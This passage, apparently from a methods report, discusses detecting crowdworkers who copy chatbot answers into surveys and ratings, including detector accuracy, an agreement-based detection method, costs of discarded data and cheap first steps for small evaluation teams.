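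Both estimates are open to doubt. Prolific paid for the first study and made the detector it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 by people, but that Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it. A detector that misses about 2 per cent of such programs could still get a perfect score on 125 surveys, and it could miss more if the programs' makers try to evade detection. In the second study, 2.4 per cent of people tested in person failed. People at home may pay less attention, so some of the online failures could come from careless people rather than AI.

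Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that this debate confuses people who use a chatbot for help with programs that run on their own. Two of the five coauthors have ties to Prolific, but the distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A platform can check that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may still paste an article into a chatbot and ask for a score.

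Ratings are particularly hard to check for AI use because a number from 1 to 7 gives researchers no text to analyse and no pasting to detect. Response speed may not reveal it either. In a survey of researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 who had noticed AI use in their data cited unusually fast answers as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant.

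Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that analyzes the ratings themselves. Researchers first get a chatbot's answers to the questions the raters answered. Suppose the chatbot calls both article 1 and article 2 "fair". Two people who have read the articles should agree more often when both judge article 1 than when one judges article 1 and the other article 2. If they copied a similar chatbot, they should agree about equally often in both cases.

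The method needs items that several people rate, which is another reason to include a common set. It is suited to detecting raters who copy some or all of their answers from AI. It may miss someone who reads an article, forms a view and then asks a chatbot whether to change it. It would also give a low score to an honest rater whose opinions happened to match the chatbot's.

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin tried this with another 50 people on Prolific and suspected none of using it, although the drop from four suspects to none could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected fewer people, but 29 per cent gave irrelevant answers or wrote little more than "yes" or "no".

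### Costs and first steps

The invented study is affordable if the participants are reliable. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, two sessions totalling 35 minutes cost $8.75 per person, or $3,500 for 400 people before platform fees. Poor data can more than double the cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) discarded the data from 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students would have cost $68.75. At that discard rate, the invented study would have to recruit about 911 people to get 400 usable raters, at a cost of nearly $8,000.

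A small team seldom needs the whole design. It can start by hiding who wrote each output and assigning outputs to raters at random, which take almost no extra work. Having everyone rate the same 20 outputs then shows which raters are strict and allows all the raters to be compared. If the outputs concern a divisive subject, the team should ask raters for their opinions on it when they sign up and report results separately for each opinion group.

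If annotators check labels that an AI has proposed, the team's priority should be to hide the proposals for a random sample of items. A sample of 100 would be enough to detect a shift towards the AI's labels as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found.

Swapping the author labels can usually wait. It matters to a company that wants to know how customers will react to text labelled as AI-generated, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model can leave the labels off.
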